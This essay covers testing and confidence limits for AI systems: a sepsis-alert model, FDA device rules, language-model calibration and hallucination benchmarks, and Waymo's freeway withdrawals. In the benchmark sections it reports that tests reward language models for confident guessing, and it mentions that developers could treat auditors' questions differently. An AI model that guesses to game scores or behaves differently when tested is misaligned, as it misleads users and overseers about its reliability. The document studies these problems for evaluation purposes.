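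*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside test so far. It covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model and was using it for live alerts. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases it could score in time.

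| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Threshold needed (on a scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score in time | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

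This is a large improvement over the old version, which ran silently on the same patients and had ranking scores between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version scored higher at every site, and its results are broadly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The model did better at the two sites where most sepsis began in the emergency department, as expected from the explanation about the mix of patients.

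Copying another hospital's alert threshold is risky because the same score can mean different things at different hospitals. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, where the threshold is 37, even though both hospitals tuned the model beforehand. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would catch fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

The last row of the table shows a limit on coverage. Epic advises against using the score in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available. Patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count never had a usable score, and Wong and colleagues left them out. With those patients included, the model caught about 42 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan instead of 60, and about 54 percent at Emory. A hospital could improve coverage by running blood tests faster, without changing the software.

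Alert fatigue also remains a problem. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and Wong and colleagues estimate that hospital staff would have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours greatly reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

Wong and colleagues also checked whether the model only flags cases that doctors already suspect. They moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a bacterial culture or a lactate blood test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The ranking scores fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. So the second version gives some real warning, typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours when it catches a case.

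Because the alarm was live, however, it could influence its own results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to decide whether a patient had a suspected infection. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests the effect was small. Patients with untreated sepsis were not counted as cases. The researchers also did not measure whether the alarm saves lives.

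In August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first. Hospitals can tune the second version on their own records, so a good result at Emory does not validate the copy running elsewhere. Wong and colleagues recommend that each health system test its own copy. Such a test is independent of Epic, but it is not third-party verification because the hospital is Epic's customer.

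### What the FDA asks for

IDx-DR's authorization in April 2018 created a new category of device, and the FDA attached binding conditions to it. The decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, lists them. A company that sells such a device must:

- measure its accuracy under the conditions in which clinics will use it, with confidence intervals;
- measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera;
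- provide a training program and test whether it works;
- describe on the label which patients and clinical setting it was tested in, and warn against looking for other diseases;
- write a protocol stating how large a change to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

Under IDx's protocol, a change of that size requires a new submission to the FDA before the company can sell the altered version.

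These conditions apply to retinal software. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in general, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The 67-page draft covers a product's whole life, from development and risk assessment to clinical use, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *AI as health care* that the agency expects developers to validate performance across representative populations, deal with bias early, and monitor the device after sale for problems such as drift, a gradual change in the data or in performance.

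Some evidence exists on how both systems perform across patient subgroups. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on IDx-DR's accuracy, although it wrongly flagged fewer people over 65. Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis model's performance varied with each group's sepsis rate but showed no other major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity. Monitoring a system after sale is harder because hospitals have to keep producing correct diagnoses to compare with the system's results.

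The draft was not yet final in April 2026, when MedTech Dive reported that the head of the FDA's device center still planned to finish it. The FDA had put it on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower priorities. Even final guidance would only be advice. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the FDA says its guidance documents create no legally enforceable duties.

Guidance on planned changes is further along. The FDA finalized it in December 2024 (RAPS, 2024) and reissued it in August 2025. A developer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future modifications and how the developer will assess each one. Once the FDA authorizes the device with this plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. This suits software that is retrained regularly,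 provided the plan sets the tests and pass marks before anyone sees the results.

Some medical software does not need FDA review, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision-support programs from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify for this exclusion, a program must not analyze medical images, and it must let health professionals review the basis for its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on the program. IDx-DR does not qualify, because it analyzes images and gives a result that no doctor has to check.

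Whether a risk score calculated from hospital records is exempt from FDA review depends largely on how much the staff can see of how it works. Epic said in 2021 that its customers had "complete transparency" into the sepsis model, while the Michigan researchers criticized it as opaque. If a program is exempt, the hospital has to test it itself. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without doing their own testing.

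## Language models and limits on stated confidence

The US label for IDx-DR names one camera and excludes anyone under 22. General language models such as ChatGPT have no comparable list of limits. People ask them about tax law, wiring and rashes, and no developer has tested every subject that comes up. Developers also keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders can't work out which subjects it covers well.

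When a model has no stated boundary, users depend heavily on its confidence. If that confidence always fell when the model was likely to be wrong, users could manage without a boundary.

### Multiplying three ratings

At the end of 2025, an engineer with twenty years in aerospace suggested on an online forum that language models should declare their limits, as good engineering models do. Each answer would come with three ratings:

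- *Coverage* is how much of the training data deals with the topic. Dense coverage gets 95 percent, moderate coverage 66 and sparse coverage 33.
- *Position* is whether the question lies between cases the model knows (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation), and how far away the nearest known case is. Interpolation gets 95 percent near a known case and 75 far from one. Extrapolation gets 50 and 25.
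- *Stability* is how little the answer changes when the user rewords the question. The ratings are 95, 75 and 50 percent.

The overall confidence is the product of the three. The engineer gave two examples:

| Question | Coverage | Position | Stability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do my symptoms mean I have Lyme disease? | 95% | 25% | 50% | 12% |
| What is the thinnest wire allowed for a 20-amp circuit? | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

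There is plenty of medical writing about Lyme disease, but one person's symptoms can fit several illnesses, so the model should send the user to a doctor. The answer to the second question is stated directly in electrical codes.

The engineer chose the percentages only as illustrations, and acknowledged that multiplying them treats the three factors as independent when they are related. Suppose a right answer requires three conditions, each with a 95 percent chance of holding. Multiplying gives an 86 percent chance that all three hold, which is correct if they are independent. The chance rises to 95 percent if they always fail together and falls to 85 percent if no two ever do, so the product is close to the lowest possible figure.

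The rule also can't assign any answer more than 86 percent confidence, because the top rating is 95. Even a correct answer about the capital of France would get 86 percent, and a user who wanted only answers with at least 90 percent confidence would never get one.

The ratings also may not measure the chance of being right. A model can extrapolate and be correct, like the image classifier that recognized the overexposed cat. It can also give a fairly stable answer that is wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The right answer is 1. Stability was more informative on another question in the paper, where a request for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, produced three different wrong dates in three attempts.

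Some theory supports the coverage rating. Kalai and colleagues study facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from other facts. They expect that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. An outsider can't apply this directly, because counting how often a fact appears requires the training data.

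### Asking the same question five times

The engineer later replaced the ratings with things a user can observe. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* describes the experiment, in which the engineer asked four models for the total playing time, in hours, of one season in each of eight sports leagues, from the NFL to Finnish women's basketball. The models could search the web, but no website listed the answer, so they had to find the number of games and calculate the total.

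Each model answered each question five times, in separate sessions with memory of earlier chats switched off. The engineer ran the series twice, which gave 320 answers in 64 groups of five. The engineer also asked the model in each prompt how confident it was.

In this experiment, "accuracy" meant numerical closeness to the truth, so an answer 10 percent too high was 90 percent accurate. About 93 percent of the answers were within 10 percent of the truth, and 79 percent were within 2 percent. Stability was one minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean.

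The models' stated confidence was almost useless as a guide to their accuracy. The R² between the two, the share of the variation in one that a linear fit to the other explains, was 0.02. One model stated 90 percent confidence in an answer that was almost 30 percent off. Stability was a much better guide to accuracy, with an R² of 0.94.

Some groups were more stable than they were accurate. For example, ChatGPT-5-mini repeatedly overestimated the number of games in the Finnish league. To find such cases, the engineer turned web search off and asked the models an easier question, which was the winning score in the last game of each league's season. If a model refused to answer, the engineer took this as a sign that its training data lacked the league and dropped the group. This left 52 groups and raised the R² to 0.995.

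That number is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy and stability are calculated from the same five answers. Suppose four answers are exactly right and the fifth is 15 percent too low. The average accuracy is 97 percent and the stability is 93 percent. If the fifth is 30 percent too low, accuracy falls to 94 percent and stability to 86 percent. Doubling the error roughly doubles both losses, so groups with one bad answer out of five fall close to a straight line by arithmetic alone. However, five identical answers that are all 30 percent too low would have a stability of 100 percent with an accuracy of only 70 percent.

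The engineer developed the procedure on half of the data and tested it on the other half, where the largest error was 3.6 percent. Both halves used the same eight leagues and the same question, so the test shows that the pattern repeats and that it holds for one model the first half didn't include, but not that the procedure works on other subjects. The engineer calls the work exploratory and notes that the procedure suits only questions with a numerical answer.

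The refusal check also works better for some models than for others. When asked about games played after their training data ended, ChatGPT-5-mini always declined, but Gemini 3 Flash answered 69 percent of the time. If a model guesses that often, an answer is only weak evidence that it has the relevant information.

The experiment still supports an easy precaution for users who don't know the right answer, which is to ask the model the same question five separate times. If the answers disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the model may have made the same mistake each time.

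### A price for wrong answers

Language models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right earns a higher score on average than answering "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to score well on these tests therefore encourage *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements.

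Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels, leaving p > t. So answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the target.

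With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1, or 9 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 9 = 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 − 0.50 × 9 = −4.00 |

A target of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, and a target of 0.75 makes it 3. (The paper gives 2 for the second case, but its formula gives 3.) A target of zero gives an ordinary exam with no penalty for guessing.

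Someone who knows how much harm a mistake does can also calculate the confidence target from it. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, the target should be k/(1 + k). For a question about drug doses, k might be 19, which gives a target of 95 percent. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalties in general tests to real harms, which vary with the user and the purpose. They think it matters more that the instructions state the target, because a model can't adjust its caution to an unstated penalty.

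They also point out that an auditor can check the result by comparing right and wrong answers at several confidence targets. Suppose an auditor asks a model 1,000 questions with a target of 0.75, then asks the same 1,000 with a target of 0.9. The model answers 600 the first time and 400 of those the second time. Its confidence on the 200 questions it dropped should have been between 75 and 90 percent, so about 150 to 180 of its first answers to those questions should be right.

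If only 110 of the 200 were right, the model was overconfident about them. The auditor could easily miss this by looking only at the total. If 392 of the other 400 answers were right, the model got 502 out of 600, or 84 percent, which is above the target of 75 percent.

The scoring rule favors a model that states its true chance of being right, but the model still has to learn to estimate that chance. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train it. The model gives an answer and a confidence p. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty equal to the squared difference between p and that 1 or 0. The average penalty is smallest when p equals the true chance of being right. If a model is right about 70 percent of the time on some kind of question, stating 70 percent gives an average penalty of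 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, while stating 95 percent gives 0.27.

After this training, the user can choose any confidence target, and the software withholds answers whose stated confidence is below it. But the reward covers calibration only on the training questions, so a model may be well calibrated about school mathematics and still overconfident about maritime law.

### Conformal prediction

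*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that gives a guarantee even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. A tester measures how the model's stated confidence relates to the right answers on a held-out sample, a set of labeled questions that the developer didn't use for training.

For multiple-choice questions with a desired success rate of 90 percent, it works like this:

1. The tester runs the model on, for example, 99 held-out questions and records the probability it gave to the *correct* option each time.
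2. The tester sorts these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.15.
3. For each new question, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the software keeps the first two. If it gives one option 0.97, the software keeps only that one. When the model is uncertain, the software keeps more options, possibly all four, which would give the user almost no information.

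The set contains the correct option at least 90 percent of the time. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the questions are ranked by the probability of the correct option. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being in the top 90, where its correct option passes the cutoff. The guarantee is the same for a poor model, but the sets are larger.

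The general rule for choosing which places count is to add one to the number of held-out questions, multiply by the desired success rate, and round up. Here, that gives 100 × 0.9, or 90.

A chatbot usually has to give one answer or none. *Conformal abstention* uses a similar method to limit how often the chatbot gives a wrong answer. The tester first needs a confidence score for each question, which could be found, for example, by asking the question ten times and taking the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The chatbot then answers only if the score reaches a cutoff.

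Suppose the tester has 499 held-out questions and wants to give wrong answers to at most 5 percent of all questions. For each possible cutoff, the tester counts the wrong answers, adds one as an allowance for the new question, and divides by 500:

| Cutoff | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (Wrong + 1) / 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 8 | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 24 | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | 380 | 50 | 10.2% |

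The tester chooses 0.8, the lowest cutoff that stays within the limit. The next question from the same source then has at most a 5 percent chance of getting a wrong answer.

The 5 percent is a share of all questions, including those the software declines, so software that never answered anything would meet the guarantee. In the example, 24 of the software's 300 answers were wrong. That is 8 percent, which is the error rate that matters to someone reading an answer.

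The guarantee also holds only on average over the possible held-out samples. With 99 questions, an unlucky sample can easily produce a cutoff whose true success rate is 85 percent instead of 90. A larger sample reduces this risk.

The promised 90 percent is also an average over questions. Suppose 80 percent of the questions are routine and 20 percent are specialized, and the set contains the right option for 97 percent of the routine ones but only 62 percent of the specialized ones. Overall, the set contains the right option 90 percent of the time, but for a specialist who asks only specialized questions, it does so only 62 percent of the time.

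The same example shows the effect of distribution shift. If a law firm buys the system and 60 percent of its questions are specialized, the success rate falls to 0.4 × 97 + 0.6 × 62, or 76 percent. The software is unchanged and gives no warning of the drop. The tester could set a separate cutoff for specialized questions, but this requires enough labeled examples of them and a reliable way to recognize a new one. A general chatbot may receive any question, so nobody can collect a held-out sample that represents every use.

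### AA-Omniscience as an outside measurement

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of what models know and whether they admit what they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models get no web search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

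Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a statement that the tested model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

The test's main measure is a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*:

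hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not among all the questions it answered.

Two invented models show how misleading the rate can be by itself. Each gets 1,000 questions and gives no partially correct answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
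|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% |
| Model B | 300 | 140 | 560 | 20% | 32% |

Model B has a third of model A's hallucination rate but gives more than twice as many wrong answers. Its rate is low because it declines to answer most of the 700 questions it fails to answer correctly. The rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer. Users also need to know how often that happens, so the rate has to be read alongside accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

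In autumn 2026, the leading models differed widely. The effort setting in this table controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model (effort setting) | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | below 79% | more than 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | about 57% | 79% | about 12 |
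| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | about 65% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48% | about 2 |

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra and ranks the model's accuracy second to Fable's. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the figures for Opus and the two Gemini models. Fable's accuracy is on the test's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis).

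Fable and Opus have similar hallucination rates, but Fable gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and Opus about 17, because Fable answers more questions correctly. Argon gives about 2 wrong answers per 100 but answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Which model is best depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The net score deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50 percent in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. Fable has the highest net score at 67, followed by Carbon at 54, Opus at 48 and Argon at 46.

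With a confidence target of 90 percent, each wrong answer would lose 9 points. The same results would then give Argon about 29, Carbon about 17, Fable about −29 and Opus about −90. Carbon overtakes Fable once the penalty for a wrong answer is about three times the reward for a right one. This is a little unfair to Fable and Opus, because they were told to answer only if confident, but not how confident they had to be. They might have abstained more often if the prompt had included the target.

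Kalai and colleagues argue that adding special tests for hallucination won't change much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this. In the version of its main ranking launched in October 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent and a low hallucination rate for 5 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Counting the hallucination rate separately can penalize a model for improving, though. Take a model with 790 right answers, 120 wrong ones and 90 abstentions, roughly like Fable. If it learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to skip, it has 800 right answers and still 120 wrong ones. But its hallucination rate rises from 57 to 60 percent, because the rate is a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and those have fallen from 210 to 200. Its contribution to the ranking falls slightly, from 10.04 points to 10.00.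 The net score doesn't have this fault, but a model that never answered would get 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42 percent of the questions.

Hallucination rates can fall quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent at max effort for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. Accuracy rose only modestly, so the model mostly learned to decline questions that its predecessor would have guessed at.

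The hallucination rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model had a hallucination rate of 15 percent and an accuracy of 50 percent on the old version of the test. Four weeks later, on version 1.1, its hallucination rate was 4 percent and its accuracy 48 percent. Its wrong answers fell from about 7.5 per 100 questions to about 2. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51 percent on the old version and 50 percent on the new one.

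Artificial Analysis had removed questions that were public or that most models could answer, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The corrections may account for part of Argon's improvement, since a good answer to a faulty question counts as an error. The change of questions cut one model's errors by more than two-thirds but left another's error rate almost the same, so customers could not apply a general correction factor. A conformal cutoff set for Argon on the old questions would have been needlessly strict on the new ones, and if Argon's error rate had risen instead, the guarantee would have failed.

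### What a tester can check through an interface

Anyone who can send prompts to a model and read its replies can do much of this testing without the developer's help. A tester can ask questions with known answers and count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The tester can also ask for a confidence figure with each answer and compare those figures with the results. Changing the confidence target in the instructions shows whether the model becomes more cautious when mistakes are penalized more heavily. Repeating and rewording the questions shows how stable the answers are.

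Testers can also build their own confidence estimate from a model's replies. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) does this with the same kind of formula as the suitability filter, a weighted sum of signals converted into a probability. In tests on three language models that are now old, its estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than earlier methods that also used only the replies. A formula fitted to one model also worked on the others when the questions came from the same collection, so an outside tester could fit the formula once and apply it to a new model. This result doesn't establish how well the formula works on a different kind of question.

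A model's interface doesn't show whether the model saw the test questions during training, but testers can partly check by comparing its scores on questions published online with its scores on private ones. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models in October 2026 and found that the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so the models as a group showed no gain from publication.

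The tester also needs to know which settings the results apply to. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11 percent at high effort but 4 percent at medium effort, so a company that tests one setting can't rely on the result for the other. Likewise, AA-Omniscience measures what models can recall without web search, so its results don't carry over to the many people who use chatbots with search switched on. Developers can also replace a model without changing its interface, which the tester can detect only by keeping some questions private and asking them again from time to time.

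Even access to the interface may depend on the developer. When Artificial Analysis published its results for the two Gemini 4 models, Google had released the models only to selected users, so most outsiders could not have repeated the test. A developer that recognizes a tester's account could also treat the tester's questions differently, as in the audits that Godinot and colleagues studied.

The number of questions limits how precisely a tester can describe the boundary of a model's knowledge. A tester who checks whether answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time needs 300 such answers for a margin of error of about 3 points. Doing this for each of AA-Omniscience's original 42 topics would take 12,600 answers, all with that stated confidence. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, or about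 71 per topic if they are spread evenly. With 71 answers, the margin is about 7 points. The test can therefore rank models overall but gives only a rough idea of the limits of a particular model's knowledge. A company that needs a model for one subject, such as building codes, would learn more from writing 300 questions on that subject.

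## Driverless cars on California freeways and the UN rules of 2026

Few developers of language models state which subjects their systems are fit for, but the operator of a driverless car has to decide which roads it may use. In 2026, Waymo, an Alphabet company that carries passengers in driverless cars, twice took its cars off freeways after some had driven into construction zones. The second time, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had ordered it to do so in that state. That year, governments meeting at the UN also agreed on the first global rules for how manufacturers must define the limits of driverless cars and show that the cars are safe within them.

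### Two withdrawals in six months

On May 18, 2026, several Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused its highway service that month, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). In June, it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the problem. Its recall report to the federal government described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The cars began to return to freeways at the end of July.

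On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers drive in front of traffic to slow it down. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down.

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11. The order covers the permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, said the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents in May.

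The order became public on November 17. The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five metropolitan areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo told reporters that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and nothing was hit, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That may be fair for the traffic break, but it is hard to accept for the construction zones, given the dozen or more incursions that Waymo had reported in June.

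Before the cars can return, Waymo has to show that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline. Testing whether the system is reliable also requires a maximum acceptable failure rate. If the fleet met 1,000 closures a week, a 1 percent failure rate would mean ten incursions each week.

### Were the work zones inside the domain?

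The DMV's stated reason for the order is the danger to people in the work zones, not that the cars had gone beyond their permit. That reason doesn't establish whether the approved domain included freeway work zones.

If the stated domain included work zones, it was larger than the validated one, since the cars repeatedly failed under conditions they were approved for. If it excluded them, the cars failed to recognize its boundary, since they should have detected each closure in time to stay out of it. Even with work zones excluded, Waymo's cars would have needed to recognize them, because crews can close a lane overnight and a fixed map alone cannot keep cars away from new closures.

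This may be why the restriction covers whole freeways rather than only their work zones. A car that does not recognize a work zone cannot follow a rule to avoid work zones, but it can tell from its map and position whether it is on a freeway. As a result, Waymo has to give up every freeway trip, including those that would not have encountered a closure.

### Recognizing a closure and responding to it

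A driverless car can enter a closed lane for at least three reasons. It may not detect the closure, it may detect it too late, or it may detect it in time but plan the wrong path. These faults look the same from outside the car, but each needs a different fix.

The car on Interstate 280 probably detected the patrol cars, because it tried to get around them, but it seems to have failed to recognize what they were doing. A patrol car weaving slowly across the lanes looks like an obstacle based on its position and speed alone, but a human driver understands that the officer wants everyone to stay behind.

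The public facts about Route 101 fit all three explanations. Potter describes the earlier recall as tied to the detection of construction zones, which suggests that recognition was at least part of the problem in the spring. Engineers could find out what went wrong in November by replaying the recordings in a simulator with the lane manually marked as closed. The fault was in recognition if the simulated car then changes lanes or stops, and in the response if it drives on. An outside investigator would need both the recordings and the software to repeat this test.

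A car is much more likely to recognize a hazard too late at freeway speed. If it takes one second to react and then brakes gently, at 3 meters per second squared, it stops in about 32 meters from 25 miles per hour but needs about 170 meters from 65 miles per hour. A detector that recognizes a row of cones from 100 meters away would give enough warning on city streets but not enough for a gentle stop on a freeway, so good results in the city do not validate the system for freeways.

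Three cars entered the same closure. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars that run the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, just as a language model can give the same wrong answer five times. The three cars should therefore not count as three independent failures. The shared software also means that a whole fleet could enter a single unusual closure.

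### What 82 percent fewer crashes can hide

Waymo often defends its cars by citing its crash record, reporting 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer serious ones. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the 82 percent figure comes from more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, but chance cannot explain so large a difference over that many miles.

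The cars can do well on average over all roads and still do badly in one condition. In an invented example, human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on every kind of road, and 1 percent of Waymo's miles are in freeway work zones.

| | Miles (millions) | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway work zones | 2.7 | 2.7 | 11 | 4 times as many |
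| Everywhere else | 267.3 | 267.3 | 38 | 86% fewer |
| Total | 270 | 270 | 49 | 82% fewer |

In this example, the cars are four times as dangerous as human drivers in work zones, and the overall reduction is still 82 percent.

If work zones made up only 0.1 percent of the miles, we could learn almost nothing about the cars' safety there from the crash record. Human drivers would be expected to have 0.27 crashes in those 270,000 miles. Cars three times as dangerous would be expected to have 0.81, with a 44 percent chance of none. Incursions are a better measure of this danger because they are much more frequent than crashes. But Waymo's figure includes only injury crashes, so incursions in which nobody is hurt would not change it.

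The data also end in June, before the cars began returning to freeways on July 29, so the 82 percent figure includes no passenger trips from the period when the corrected system failed.

Crash rates help show whether the restriction makes people safer overall. Some passengers who can no longer take a Waymo on the freeway will travel with a human driver instead. If Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on freeways, even with work zones included, the restriction could lead to more injuries among drivers and passengers. Testing this would require a crash rate for freeways alone. I think the DMV was right to act without waiting for one, because the risk in a work zone falls largely on road workers, who never chose to ride in the car, and because the first round of repairs had failed.

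### Two sets of UN rules

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, approved two texts on automated driving. They apply to systems that do all of the driving, including those that may hand control back to a person, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The texts do not cover cruise control or lane-keeping aids.

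The first text, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's member countries of the regulation on July 30, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The second text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that the United States has joined. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country in this agreement decides how much of the text to put into its own law.

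Under the new rules, an automated car has to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. Under the draft, which the law firm Sidley quotes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The draft sets no numerical performance limits and does not require any particular technology.

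### Describing the domain

According to Sidley, the draft requires manufacturers to describe four aspects of the ODD:

- its geographic limits;
- the roads, including their type, condition and speed limits;
- the environment, including weather and lighting;
- the things that move or change, such as other road users and traffic.

Sidley's summary does not mention road works. A manufacturer could cover them under road or traffic conditions, but could also forget them. Kaakai and colleagues describe the same problem of missing parameters in aviation.

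According to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, the ODD belongs to a *feature* of the system. So a car with one feature for freeways and another for city streets would have two ODDs.

Manufacturers have to consider three kinds of situation inside the ODD. *Nominal* situations are ordinary driving, such as merging into traffic. In *critical* situations, a collision is a real possibility, for example because another car suddenly cuts in. In *failure* situations, part of the automated car, such as a sensor, has broken. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* says the system must respond appropriately in all three. Road works are so common that a car should probably handle them as a nominal situation. If it drives in among the workers, the situation becomes critical, and good emergency braking would not excuse the mistake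 of driving there.

### Leaving the domain

A driverless car cannot simply switch itself off when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD). It can also leave the ODD while staying on the same road, for example if fog sets in.

The UN rules call the safe state that the car should reach a *mitigated risk condition*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes wording that the standards body SAE proposed in April 2026 for the guidance on applying the rules. Under this wording, a car that has left its ODD must aim to stop in a safe place and obey the traffic rules while doing so. This applies whether or not the feature relies on a person to take over.

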